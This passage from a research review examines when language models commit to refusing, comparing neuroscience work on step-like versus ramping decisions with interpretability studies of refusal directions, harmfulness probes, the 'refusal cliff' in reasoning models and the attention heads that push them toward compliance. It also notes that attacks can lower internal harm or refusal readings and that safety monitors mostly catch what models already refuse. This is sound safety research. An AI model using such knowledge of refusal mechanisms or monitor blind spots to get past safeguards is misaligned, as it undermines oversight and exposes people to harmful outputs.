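where n is the trial. Averaging over the neurons in trial n leaves x(t, n) and shrinks the noise. If x jumps at 300 milliseconds in that trial, the average jumps at 300 milliseconds. Averaging one neuron over many trials also shrinks the noise, but it replaces x(t, n) with its mean over trials.

Averaging over neurons removes less noise when the neurons share some of it. If the noise is independent, the average of 30 neurons is 5.5 times less noisy than a single neuron. Steinemann and colleagues report a mean correlation of 0.067 between neurons tuned to the same target. If that correlation came entirely from shared noise, averaging 30 neurons would reduce noise by a factor of only 3.2, and averaging more neurons could never reduce it by more than a factor of 3.9.

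The bigger assumption is that the neurons share a signal. If each neuron jumps at its own random time, averaging over neurons produces a ramp, just as averaging over trials does. *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making* (Lee, Tsunada and colleagues, 2022) simulates a circuit that behaves roughly like this. The combined activity of its output neurons rises steadily, while individual neurons show a mixture of step-like and ramp-like responses. This is only a simulation, but it shows that a population's activity can rise gradually even when some of its neurons step.

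Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025), in *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, tested for a shared signal in a different area, one involved in planning movements. Two monkeys judged whether a checkerboard had more red or more green squares and touched a target to answer. The model was

dx/dt = −D dΦ/dx + √(2D) ξ(t), with the rate of neuron i equal to fᵢ(x)

Φ can be pictured as a landscape on which the decision variable x tends to roll downhill, while the noise ξ, whose strength depends on D, moves it randomly. Each neuron turns x into a firing rate through its own tuning curve fᵢ. The model does not fix the shape of Φ or the tuning curves in advance, so it isn't restricted to either a step or a ramp.

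To check that the neurons shared one x, Genkin and colleagues inferred x from all the neurons except one and used it to predict the remaining neuron's activity. In the first monkey, these predictions were clearly better than those based on the neuron's own trial average. In the second, the advantage was smaller and not statistically significant. The model inferred from whole populations also predicted the monkeys' choices, with balanced accuracies of 90% and 73%, although the choices were not used to fit it.

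Genkin and colleagues found a landscape that sloped steadily toward the correct choice and had a single hill in front of the wrong one. On correct trials x slides down the slope, while on error trials noise has to push it over the hill. This differs from both the stepping and the ramping of the earlier debate. They suggest that earlier studies found a mixture of stepping and ramping neurons because the models used in those studies allowed too little flexibility in how the hidden variable translates into firing.

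For example, suppose that x rises evenly from −10 to 10 over 100 milliseconds and that a neuron's firing rate follows the sigmoid of x. The rate goes from 12% to 88% of its maximum in the middle 20 milliseconds. Someone who looks only at this neuron would see a near-step, while a neuron with a linear tuning curve would show a ramp in the same trial. A refusal probe that passes its score through a sigmoid has the same effect, so whether a refusal signal looks sudden can depend on whether the researcher plots the raw score or the probability.

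### A moment of commitment

In *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025) went further and tried to find when the rat made its decision in each trial. The rats heard clicks from the left and right and got a reward for turning to the side with more clicks. The researchers recorded from six areas in the frontal cortex and striatum, often from hundreds of neurons at once.

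The researchers first used a flexible deep-learning model to learn how the activity evolved, and found two phases. At first, the clicks drove changes in the activity. Later, the activity changed mostly on its own, in a different direction, and hardly responded to further clicks.

Luo and colleagues then built a simpler model of the change from the first phase to the second. In their model, evidence accumulates until it reaches a bound, then the decision variable freezes and every neuron switches to a second weight. The time of the switch is the estimated moment of commitment. A neuron with similar weights before and after the switch ramps up and levels off. If its weight was near zero before the switch, its activity looks like a step. The same decision can therefore produce ramps in some neurons, steps in others, and something in between in many.

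If the rat has made up its mind by the estimated time, later clicks shouldn't affect its choice. Luo and colleagues found that the influence of clicks dropped abruptly to about zero after the estimated commitment. When they aligned the same kind of data to the start of the clicks instead, the curve of influence over time was smooth, because the time of commitment varied widely between trials. Sometimes the rat committed more than a second before it moved.

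This is close to a commitment point in a language model, but there are two reasons for caution. The method found a commitment time in only 34.7% of trials. Rats were less accurate in the others, which fits the idea that they often had not committed, but the method may have missed some commitments. It also picks out moments when the evidence already strongly favors one side, so a few more clicks would seldom reverse the lead even if the rat was still listening. This could explain some of the drop, though probably not an abrupt fall to zero.

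Brains can also represent the fact that a decision has been made separately from what was decided. In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) trained two monkeys to look at a neutral target as soon as they had decided which way the dots were moving, and to report the direction only later. In LIP, the weights that predicted the first eye movement were almost exactly perpendicular to those that predicted the choice, with a mean cosine similarity of about 0.015. The two signals were still linked, because random fluctuations in the choice signal predicted later fluctuations in the signal for the first eye movement.

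Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) point out in their review, *The geometry of cognition*, that perpendicular signals don't have to come from separate groups of neurons. An activation in a language model could likewise hold information about both the choice between refusing and complying and whether the model has made that choice. A refusal direction separates refusing from complying, but it doesn't necessarily show whether the model has decided.

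### When half the trials fit each shape

Classifying single trials can fail even when the signal is clear. Hamilos and colleagues trained mice to wait about three seconds after a cue before licking for juice, and measured the activity of dopamine neurons with a fluorescent protein. The average signal ramped up until the lick, steeply before early licks and slowly before late ones.

Hamilos and colleagues then fitted a step and a straight ramp to each trial. The step fitted better in about half of the trials, and the ramp in the other half. This could mean that there were two kinds of trial, but a similar split would also be expected if the method could hardly tell the shapes apart. They considered the result ambiguous and turned to three other tests.

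The first used thresholds. They noted when the signal in each trial first crossed a low, a middle and a high level, and compared these times with the time of the lick. A step crosses all three levels at once, so the relationship should be the same for each. A ramp that starts at the cue and ends at the lick crosses a low level early in the interval and a high level late, so the crossing time should depend more steeply on the lick time as the level goes up. The slopes were 0.46, 0.70 and 0.82, in line with ramps. (Noise complicates this, because a noisy signal can cross a low threshold by accident well before a real step.)

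The second test aligned the trials on their best-fitting steps. The average showed a brief spike on top of a ramp, not a lasting step. Recordings of muscle activity and of a control protein showed a small blip at the same moment, so the mouse's movements probably caused many of the supposed steps. The third test measured the variance across trials, which fell steadily and was lowest at the lick, without the peak that steps would produce.

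All three tests favored ramps, although the trial-by-trial fits had favored neither steps nor ramps. The tests compare trials with each other, which is a more promising approach for refusal scores than labeling each run a step or a ramp and counting the labels.

### What carries over to language models

A refusal score, like S(t), is a weighted sum over many units recorded at the same moment of a single run, but the recording is far better. Steinemann and colleagues recorded only the spikes of at most 203 neurons from a large population, while software can save every activation of a language model exactly, so there is almost no measurement noise to average away. The score still fluctuates because activations also encode the topic, the wording and much else, and some of this affects any probe's output.

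Repeated runs of a language model are also more alike than repeated trials with a monkey, which is more tired in its thousandth trial than in its first. When a model is given the same prompt twice, its activations are identical up to the end of the template region, apart from tiny rounding differences. The runs diverge only when the software picks different tokens. Researchers therefore have a complete list of the random events in a run, whereas neuroscientists have to infer the random part of a decision.

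If a model refuses a prompt in some runs and complies in others, no probe at the end of the prompt can predict which runs will end in refusal, because the activation there is the same in every run. At best, the probe can estimate how often the model will refuse.

Researchers can also restart a language model's run from any token and see whether the outcome changes. They can't restart a rat's decision from a chosen moment, so Luo and colleagues had to rely on randomly timed clicks.

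The distinction between steps and ramps applies less well to language models. Brain activity changes in continuous time, so it makes sense to ask whether a fast change is gradual at a finer timescale. A language model has only layers, not further time points, between one token and the next, so every change in the score is a jump of some size. A rise over three tokens looks like a step in a plot of 2,000 tokens and like a ramp in a plot of ten. Giving the width of the change, for example the number of tokens it takes to get from 10% to 90% of the way, would be more informative than calling it a step or a ramp.

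The largest difference is that each token a language model generates after the prompt is both part of its answer and its next input. In the dot task, the evidence comes from the screen, and the monkey's deliberation doesn't change it. So Luo and colleagues' distinction between activity driven by input and activity that runs by itself has no clear equivalent in a language model.

Suppose a chat model has a 50% chance of opening with an apology, and that it refuses whenever it apologizes and complies otherwise. Its refusal score might be 0.5 at the end of the prompt and either 1 or 0 one token later. The score jumps because the software picks the first token at random and the model then takes that token as input. In a plot, the jump looks like a decision variable hitting a bound, even though nothing had been building up inside the model.

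Averaging over runs hides this kind of change completely. Let p(t) be the true chance of refusal given all the tokens up to t. Then

average of p(t + 1) over the possible next tokens = p(t)

Every run of this prompt jumps up or down at the first token, but the jumps cancel in the average over all runs, which stays at 0.5 throughout. Plotting the runs that refuse separately from those that comply makes the jumps visible.

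## Comparing token positions at the end of the prompt

In a chat model, the refusal score can jump at the first output token, so it is useful to compare the tokens around that point individually. Several experiments have done this with the last token of the request, each token of the template region, or the first few tokens of the answer. They suggest that tokens only a few places apart can carry different information. The end of the request mostly reflects whether the request looks harmful, while the end of the template reflects whether the model is about to refuse. The last template token is also used to predict the first word of the answer, so it is harder to tell how much of its signal reflects a decision.

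### How a refusal direction gets its position

To find their refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues computed a difference of means at every template token in every layer, which gives 160 candidates for a model with 32 layers and five template tokens. They tested each candidate on 32 harmful and 32 harmless validation requests and kept the one that changed refusal most effectively with the least effect on the model's other behavior.

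*COSMIC* (2025) also computes a separate mean for each of the last five template tokens. It gives two reasons for using this region: the activations there contain less of the request's own content, and the model is preparing its first output token.

The selected position is weak evidence of when the model decides to refuse. Arditi and colleagues considered only template tokens, so their procedure could not have chosen a token in the request or the answer. They also altered activations at every token position, not just the one the direction came from. With many candidates and only 64 validation prompts, small differences could determine which candidate is selected.

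The choice also varies between models. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) used validation prompts to select token positions for three models. They chose the last token of the prompt for Qwen-7B-Chat and the second-to-last for Gemma-2-9B. For Llama-3-8B, they chose the second-to-last token for one kind of intervention and the fifth-to-last, which marks the end of the user's turn, for another. Since the position differed between interventions on the same model, these choices probably don't locate a single moment of decision.

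### Harm and refusal at different tokens

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, by Zhao and colleagues (2025), compares the last token of the request with the last token of the template region. At both positions, the model can attend to the whole request. Zhao and colleagues chose these positions because they had noticed that the template tokens affect how often a model refuses.

Ordinary prompts can't show which activation contains what, because models refuse most harmful requests and accept most harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues therefore collected four groups:

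- harmful requests that the model refuses
- harmless requests that the model accepts
- harmful requests that the model accepts
- harmless requests that the model refuses

All of them were plain requests, without any wrapper designed to get around safety training.

The researchers defined two clusters of activations, the first from refused harmful requests and the second from accepted harmless ones, then checked which cluster the other requests were closer to. An accepted harmful request is harmful like those in the first cluster but accepted like those in the second, so the cluster it is closer to shows whether harmfulness or outcome matters more at that token.

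| Request | Closer cluster at the last request token | Closer cluster at the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted harmful | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Refused harmless | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The activations tend to group by harmfulness at the end of the request and by outcome at the end of the template, but neither grouping separates every request cleanly. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighboring positions and found the grouping by harmfulness only at the last request token.

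Activations at the last template token group by outcome, which is not very surprising because the model is about to produce an opening word that usually indicates whether it will refuse. The grouping by harmfulness at the end of the request is more informative, because the model does not have to represent accepted and refused harmful requests alike there.

### What an average of the two positions contains

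As an idealized version of this result, suppose a score at the last request token is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for harmless ones, and a score at the last template token is 1 before the model refuses and 0 before it complies.

| Request | Last request token | Last template token | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused harmful | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accepted harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepted harmful | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
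| Refused harmless | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average gives equal weight to harm and refusal, so accepted harmful requests and refused harmless requests get the same score, even though they differ on both.

A normal test set would hardly reveal the problem. If it has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and the model accepts 10% of the harmful ones and refuses 10% of the harmless ones, the average activation predicts refusal with an AUROC of 0.995. The AUROC falls to 0.875 if the four groups (harmful refused, harmful accepted, harmless refused and harmless accepted) are the same size. The last template token alone gives an AUROC of 1 in both cases.

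The same thing happens to directions. The difference of means for averaged activations is the average of the two separate differences. If the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.1 (Zhao and colleagues report about this value for Llama 2), their average has a cosine of

√((1 + 0.1)/2) ≈ 0.74

with each of them. Someone who compared the averaged direction with only one of the two would probably conclude that it measures that one. Keeping a score for every token avoids this, as Ri and colleagues do when they run a probe along the prompt.

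### Separating judged harm from refusal

Clustering shows only what the activations correlate with, so Zhao and colleagues tested what the directions do by steering, which means pushing activations along a direction and watching the output. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so this test alone could not distinguish the two directions. A harmfulness direction might cause refusal by making the request look harmful to the model, while a refusal direction might cause it more directly.

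To distinguish the two, Zhao and colleagues designed a "reply inversion task". After each request, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that detects harm normally responds with a negative phrase, but in this task it should respond with "Certainly".

For a harmless request, the model normally answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the request were harmful. Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

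For a harmful request, the model normally answered "Certainly". Steering against the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", and so did steering *toward* refusal. If the refusal direction made requests look more harmful, the model should have kept answering "Certainly". Instead, the direction seems to favor negative words even where they mean that the request is safe. This result is more informative about the refusal direction than the one for the harmless request, where the model already answered "No" without steering.

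That raises the question of whether it is really a refusal direction. A commenter on Zhao and colleagues' post about the paper pointed out that answering "No" to a question differs from declining to answer it. The reply conceded much of this, describing the name as mainly functional and saying the direction might work in a shallow way, by directly eliciting words of refusal. If the steered model were not told to choose between two words, it might decline to answer in some cases and still say something like "No" in others.

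So the task gives better evidence that the harmfulness direction affects a judgment than that the refusal direction represents a decision. Even the harmfulness result may not hold for every model. In a similar test, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that a harmfulness direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. But it flipped none in a stricter test on Llama that compared it with random directions of the same strength, so Reblitz-Richardson bases the causal claim on Qwen alone.

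### How separate are the two directions?

Reblitz-Richardson also looked for the two readings in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that reasons before it answers. At the request token, the harmfulness reading separated harmful from harmless prompts, with group means about five standard deviations apart. The harmfulness direction had a cosine of only 0.16 with the refusal direction, which was read at a later token. This extends Zhao and colleagues' finding to a reasoning model.

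A cosine of 0.16 sounds like two nearly unrelated concepts, but part of the gap could come from the change of position. A model may store the same information along different directions at different tokens. When Reblitz-Richardson built both directions at the request token of GPT-OSS, their cosine was 0.98. The prompts used for the two directions overlap heavily, since the harmful requests are mostly the refused ones, so this near-match is almost guaranteed. Inside the chain of thought, the cosine was 0.49. (Both of these figures use rescaled activations, so they may not be strictly comparable with the 0.16.)

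The cosine between the two directions also depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) built both directions from the same 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, changing only the token. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine peaked around layer 12 and was close to zero by layer 27. A single cosine for a model therefore means little without the layer. Because both directions come from the same requests, a low cosine shows only that the difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests has a different direction at each token, not that one direction represents harm and the other refusal.

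Chua and colleagues have better evidence for that from the model's answers. They averaged activations over the first 32 response tokens and built two more directions, one from harmful versus harmless answers and one from refusals versus harmful answers. At layer 27, the harm direction from the responses lined up with the one from the last request token, and the refusal direction lined up with the one from the template. Directions for different concepts were nearly perpendicular. This is hard to explain by position alone. They found that successful attacks on a model's safeguards could lower the harm reading, the refusal reading, or both, which fits the idea that there are two variables.

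Being separate doesn't make the two readings independent. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured both in the larger and newer Gemma-4-31B. One of the monitors tested, a version of a detector that Zhao and colleagues proposed, scores the activation h at the last request token as

cos(h, mean of harmful requests) − cos(h, mean of harmless requests)

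averaged over several layers. Karne used 647 harmful requests, each in three versions with the same intent but more or less explicit wording, and sampled eight answers to each version. A request counted as answered if the model complied at least once.

The harmfulness reading depended on the wording, although the intent was the same. It was also much lower for requests that the model answered. Depending on the wording, the average reading was 1.2 to 1.5 for answered requests and 3.1 to 4.9 for refused ones, in units of the standard deviation among benign prompts. The refusal reading followed the same pattern.

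This differs from the clustering result, where accepted harmful requests were closer to refused harmful ones at the last request token. In Karne's data they are closer to the benign average. The models and requests both differ, so either could explain the discrepancy. Plausibly, the harmfulness direction measures the model's estimate of how harmful a request is, and the model often answers because that estimate is low. In that case the two positions usually agree, and averaging them does less damage than in the idealized example. It would still hide the cases in which the model detects the harm and answers anyway.

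### Where the last template token gets its information

If the coming refusal is readable at the last template token, information about it must have reached that token. Leong and colleagues studied how this happens in six chat models: two versions of Gemma-2, two of Llama-3, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They paired harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length in tokens.

At each token, every attention head spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it. For each head, Leong and colleagues added up the weight that the last template token places on a region, averaged it over the prompts, and computed

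attention shift = average weight for harmful requests − average weight for harmless requests

Most of the large positive shifts were toward the template region, and the request region showed the opposite pattern. In one attention head of Llama-3-8B, for example, the weight fell mainly on "tea" for a harmless request but on the template word "assistant" for a harmful one.

Attention weights add up to 1, so if the template gets more weight, other tokens must get less. The shifts for the two regions are therefore largely the same finding. Attention weights also don't measure how much the information affects the result.

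To measure influence, the researchers first scored compliance using the difference of means between harmless and harmful requests at the last layer and the last template token. This score classified held-out requests with an average accuracy of 98.7%. They then replaced what the attention heads read from one region of a harmful prompt with what the same heads read from that region of the matching harmless prompt. They defined the region's influence as how far this replacement moved the score toward its value for the harmless prompt. They started with the most important heads and added the rest in order of importance. They left the last template token unchanged because changing it would have altered the score directly.

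Replacing information from the template region in only a few heads changed the score substantially. Replacing information from the request had much less effect, and for most models a large gap remained as more heads were included. Interventions on the template region also changed whether the models complied in their full answers.

The models still use the request, since only the request makes the template activations differ between prompts. Probably the earlier template tokens collect information about the request, and the last one reads mainly from them. Much of what determines the first word would then already be in the template region before its last token. Leong and colleagues' score separates harmful from harmless prompts, though, so the experiment can't show whether the collected information is about harm, refusal or both.

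Averaging activations over the whole prompt would give the template tokens at the end very little weight. If five of them follow a 95-token request, for example, they receive only 5% of the weight.

### The first few output tokens

The same question arises for tokens at the start of the answer. Leong and colleagues and later authors report that Qi and colleagues found in 2024 that safety training mainly changes a model's output probabilities over the first few tokens. Qi and colleagues called this shallow safety alignment. It suggests that refusal should be easiest to detect at the start of the answer.

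Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, tested this with a classifier that uses only output probabilities. It flags requests as harmful before the model has written anything. To build it, they computed for every token v in the vocabulary

Δ(v) = |average probability of v after harmful requests − average probability of v after harmless requests|

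and kept the 500 tokens with the largest difference. A new request then has 500 numbers, the probabilities of these tokens as the first word of the answer, rescaled to add up to 1. The classifier flags the request if its numbers are close enough to those of the five most similar requests in a set of known harmful ones.

The researchers then tried the second and third output positions. They had the model generate its most likely token at each step and recorded the probabilities for the next token.

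| Output positions used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First | 96.6% |
| Second | 92.2% |
| Third | 84.5% |
| First and second | 96.5% |
| First, second and third | 95.2% |

Adding the second position did not improve the classifier, and adding the third made it slightly worse. Using more tokens does not always help, even when the extra tokens are informative by themselves.

Despite this result, the model may still represent its decision after writing the first word. Once it has written "Sorry", it no longer has to give "Sorry" a high probability. Part of the difference between refusing and complying is now in the words already written, which this classifier doesn't take into account. The activation at the second position can still contain everything the first one did, plus the first word. The classifier also compares requests by distance without learning how much each position should count, so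 less informative positions can dilute a more informative one. A trained probe might have learned to ignore them. The 96.6% measures how well the classifier separates harmful from harmless requests, not refusals from compliant answers.

### Is the last template token special?

One could object that the last template token would look important even if the model didn't decide whether to refuse there. The activation at this position can include information from the whole prompt. The token is also the same every time, so the activation doesn't vary with the identity of the word, as it does at the end of a request. Finally, the model predicts the first word of its response from this position, and that word differs between refusals and compliant answers. Any probe should therefore do well here.

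The last request token and the last template token can both attend to the whole request, so access to the request can't explain the difference between them in Zhao and colleagues' results. The need to predict the reply's opening word is a better explanation. The model predicts that word at the last template token. At the last request token, it has no immediate use for the opening word because the next token is fixed formatting. This would produce the shift from harmfulness to outcome that they found. It would also explain why their refusal direction favored "No" in the reply inversion task.

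Some measures of refusal make the problem worse. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) measures refusal at the first output token, as the difference in probability between typical refusal openers, such as "Sorry", and all other tokens. If a researcher chooses a direction for its effect on this measure, that direction will affect opening words, whatever else it does.

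Geometry adds another complication. Reblitz-Richardson estimated how many independent dimensions the activations use at each position, with a measure called the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one of the main axes of the data, so if the variance is split equally among k axes, the ratio is k. At the control token where the template ends and the answer begins, the ratio was between 8.6 and 14.7 in all four models tested. At tokens inside the text, it was above 33 in the three models with a reported value.

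This affects how to read cosines, because two random directions in k dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√k in size, which is 0.26 for 15 dimensions and 0.016 for 4,096. In OLMo-3, 5% of random directions matched to the activations at the control token had cosines above 0.41. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore unremarkable at this token, although it would be striking in the full space. Reblitz-Richardson also warns that the model's layout favors finding content and decision in separate directions, because the text tokens hold most of the content and the narrow control token holds the decision.

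Still, there is good evidence that these are not the only reasons the last template token is special. Lee and colleagues ran their classifier on Gemma-7B before and after its chat and safety training. Both versions have processed the whole prompt when they predict the next word, but average accuracy was 68% before the training and 94% after it. The comparison is somewhat unreliable, because the version without this training scored 0% on one set of harmful requests and 94% on the set that also supplied the classifier's reference examples. That gap looks more like the result of a badly placed cutoff than a complete lack of information.

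Reblitz-Richardson found something similar in activations. The refusal direction of the finished OLMo-3 model had a cosine of 0.155 with the direction from the same kind of comparison before chat training. Only 5% of comparable random directions had a cosine above 0.07, so the two directions are somewhat related. But they are far from identical, even though repeated estimates of each agreed closely. Chat training therefore appears to have created most of the refusal direction, which we wouldn't expect if only the token's position mattered.

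The signal also reflects more than the first few words of the answer. In six models, Lee and colleagues' classifier was more accurate with its full set of tokens than with refusal openers alone. Joad and colleagues got a usable direction from the fifth-to-last token of Llama-3's prompt, where the next token is always the same formatting token. Leong and colleagues found that middle-layer harmfulness probes from the last template token also detected harmful content over the first 50 tokens of an answer.

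The objection therefore seems right about the weaker claim. A probe that predicts refusal well at the last template token doesn't show that the model decided there, since some of the information was available earlier and some of it concerns only the response's wording. It would be useful to test whether a probe at that token can still distinguish refusals from compliant answers when both open with the same word.

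The difference between predicting and deciding matters most for a reasoning model, because at the end of the prompt it has not yet written its chain of thought. When Reblitz-Richardson gave GPT-OSS reasoning that argued against seven benign requests, the model refused all seven. Outcomes also sometimes changed from refusal to compliance. The model's activations at the end of the prompt therefore had not settled the outcome.

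## Tracking refusal signals token by token

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens between the end of the prompt and its final answer, and researchers can measure a refusal signal at each one. Studies that did this report quite different curves. In one, the signal stays high until the last few tokens and then falls sharply. In another it follows a U shape, and in a third it drops at the first token. The studies probably disagree mostly because they measured different things, but averaged curves alone aren't enough to confirm this.

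### A plateau and a cliff

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin and colleagues tested ten open reasoning models. These included R1-8B and R1-7B, small Llama and Qwen models trained on reasoning text from the much larger DeepSeek-R1.

Each model had its own logistic-regression probe, trained on last-layer activations at the last closing token. Closing tokens are the fixed tokens that end a chain of thought (for example, a line break, an end-of-thinking marker and another line break). An output counted as a refusal if its first 32 tokens contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". The probes classified over 95% of held-out examples correctly.

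They then applied the probe to every token from the start of the prompt to the end of the reasoning, with positions rescaled to run from 0 to 100. In models that often answered harmful requests, the refusal score rose gradually, stayed high for most of the reasoning and fell abruptly at the closing tokens, a drop they call the refusal cliff. The plateau before the drop was about as high as in safer models of the same family. Phi and Qwen3-Thinking models showed little or no cliff, and in some safer models the score rose toward the end.

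The cliff depends on what comes before the closing tokens. These tokens are identical in every run, but the cliff appeared only for harmful requests. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short and inserted the closing tokens early, the cliff shrank and the models refused more often.

It is less clear what the probe detects. In the training examples, the model refused every harmful request and answered every harmless one, so a probe that detected only harm would have been just as accurate. At the closing tokens, the probe must detect something besides harm, because it gives low scores to harmful requests that the model is about to answer. On the plateau, it could be detecting little more than harm.

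### What the mean would say about such a run

Suppose the refusal score in a 1,000-token run is 0.90 for the first 995 tokens and 0.10 for the last five, and the model then complies. The mean score is 0.896. In a second run, the score is 0.85 throughout and the model refuses. Ranking the runs by mean score would wrongly make the first seem more likely to end in refusal, whereas the final scores, 0.10 and 0.85, rank them correctly.

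The numbers are invented, but Yin and colleagues found similar plateaus in models that behave very differently. A mean over the run mostly measures the height of the plateau, so it doesn't predict well how the model will answer. It could still help detect harmful requests, since the score is high for nearly the whole run.

Yin and colleagues instead used the difference between the plateau and the final score, which is 0.80 for the first run above and 0 for the second. They picked the 700 training examples with the largest difference and trained R1-8B and R1-7B to handle them safely. On one benchmark, harmful answers fell from about 32% to 5% in R1-8B and from 31% to 3% in R1-7B. Training on the full set of roughly 40,000 examples lowered these rates to 2.5% and 1%. These results suggest that the difference is useful for choosing examples, but without a comparison to 700 random ones, it's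 hard to say how much the choice contributed.

Some summaries would miss the cliff even though they preserve token order. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) applies cumulative max-pooling, which keeps the highest value so far, and then summarizes each run's probe curve with statistics such as its mean, maximum, last value and variance. If the maximum is taken over scores, the curve can never fall, and its last value always equals its maximum.

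### The attention heads behind the drop

To find out what lowers the score, Yin and colleagues looked at individual attention heads at the closing tokens. Each head adds its own vector to the activation. They isolated that vector, Δh, by setting the other heads in the layer to zero, and applied the probe without its sigmoid:

s = w · Δh + b

Most heads had little effect on the refusal score, but a few pushed it strongly toward compliance. Switching off 3% of the identified heads reduced harmful answers to below 10%, and switching off 10% more than doubled the refusal score at the last token.

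This is good evidence that these heads affect whether the model refuses. It is weaker evidence about when they do so, because the formula for switching off a head scales its output over the whole sequence. The heads may have had their effect during the reasoning, well before the closing tokens. Switching them off only at the closing tokens would be a better test of timing.

All the test requests were also harmful, so the model may have become more likely to refuse any request. Yin and colleagues warn that removing a head can harm unrelated abilities, that the rest of the model can compensate for the loss, and that removing many heads can make the output break down.

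### Separating refusals from compliance

Ri and colleagues compared runs that ended in refusal with runs that ended in compliance, and measured how far apart their activations were at each token position. Their main models were Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. They generated one run per prompt and counted it as a refusal if at least three of four classifiers classified the final answer as one.

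The probe for the first reasoning token used the last layer. Its AUROC was 0.84 to 0.95 when harmful and benign requests were scored separately, and 0.90 to 0.97 when they were pooled. The separate scores are more informative because a probe that only distinguished harmful requests from benign ones would do no better than guessing within either group, although it could still benefit from detecting *how* harmful a request looks. Because each prompt was run only once, the result mainly shows that the activation distinguishes prompts the model tends to refuse from prompts it tends to answer.

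Ri and colleagues trained a probe on the first word alone. It did little better than guessing, with a pooled AUROC of about 0.50 for Qwen3 and Olmo, 0.52 for Phi and 0.60 for GPT-OSS.

They also looked for the point in the prompt where this information appears. They chose 20 evenly spaced positions, excluding the template tokens because these are the same for every request, and trained a separate probe at each position. The probes predicted the outcome poorly over most of the prompt and much better near the end. AUROC and balanced accuracy increased slowly before the final rise, while the Fisher ratio, their measure of distance between the groups, rose more abruptly.

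This seems to conflict with *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026), which compares nearly identical harmful and harmless prompts and traces which activations make the model more likely to write "I'm sorry". In that paper, the signal starts at the harmful word, in shallow to intermediate layers, and immediately spreads to the tokens that follow.

The two results can both be right. Harmful words come at different places in different requests, so averaging across requests would turn sudden changes at those words into a gradual rise. That could explain the slight climb before the end, but not the jump. The jump may have more to do with the layer. In the last layer, an activation in the middle of a request mostly helps predict the next word of that request, which has little to do with refusing. Repeating the 20-position test in the middle layers would show whether the outcome becomes readable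 earlier there.

### The Fisher ratio and the U-shaped curve

For the reasoning itself, Ri and colleagues plot the Fisher ratio at 100 normalized positions. Their formula simplifies to

J(t) = ‖μ_R(t) − μ_C(t)‖² / tr Σ_W(t)

Here μ_R(t) is the mean activation at position t over the runs that end in refusal, and μ_C(t) is the same for the runs that end in compliance. The double bars denote length, so the numerator is the squared distance between the two means. Σ_W(t) is the within-class covariance, summed over the two groups, which describes how much the runs in each group vary around that group's mean. Its trace, tr, is the sum of the variances of all the entries in the activation. Before J is computed, each entry is rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1 at every position.

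J was high at the first reasoning token, low through the middle, and high again at the last. All four main models had this U shape, as did five others, including R1-8B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

It would be natural to conclude that the model loses track of the outcome in the middle of its reasoning. The formula doesn't support that, because J also falls when the runs in each group become more varied. If the two groups are the same size, then

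J = 2f / (1 − f)

where f is the share of the total variance that lies between the groups. If f falls from 1% to 0.2%, J falls from 0.020 to 0.004. This could happen because the group means move closer together, or because the means stay where they are and everything else varies five times as much.

The second explanation fits the way these runs progress. Most runs of a model begin with one of a few stock openings. In the middle, one run may be about chemistry and another about the plan for a short story, so their activations differ. Near the end, many runs become similar again, for example because they contain a summary and the lead-up to an answer. The measurements could therefore form a U-shaped curve even if the information about refusal stayed the same throughout.

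J can also be low when prediction is nearly perfect. Suppose activations have 4,096 entries with variance 1 in each group, and the group means differ by 4 in a single entry. Then J is 16/8,192, or about 0.002, yet that one entry separates the groups with an AUROC of 0.998. Rescaling the entries changes J somewhat but not the general point. A probe trained separately at each position could find such an entry. Its AUROC through the middle of the reasoning would show whether the information disappears there or is only obscured by other variation.

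### A drop at the start of reasoning

*First Token Matters* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) places the important change at the start of the chain of thought. The paper compares R1-8B, R1-7B and a related 14-billion-parameter model with ordinary chat models from the same families.

They first identified 200 attention heads involved in refusal in each of the smaller chat models. From the effect of removing these heads, averaged over the tokens of a prompt, they derived one refusal vector v for each layer. The refusal projection at token t is the average over all L layers:

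S(t) = [h₁(t) · v₁ + … + h_L(t) · v_L] / L

On harmful requests, the projection in the reasoning models partly tracked the projection in the chat models until the end of the prompt. At the first generated token, it stayed high in the chat models but dropped in the reasoning models.

To measure the drop, Yang and colleagues took the gap between the two models, G = S(chat) − S(reasoning), and computed how much it widened from the last prompt token to the first generated one:

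R = [G(first generated) − G(last prompt)] / m

where m is the average absolute size of the four projections involved. To get a feeling for R, imagine that both projections equal 1 at the end of the prompt and that the chat model's stays there. Then each R corresponds to a particular new value for the reasoning model:

| Reasoning model | R, averaged over 100 harmful requests | Projection that would give this R |
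|---|---|---|
| R1-8B | 189% | −0.8 |
| R1-14B | 100% | 0.2 |
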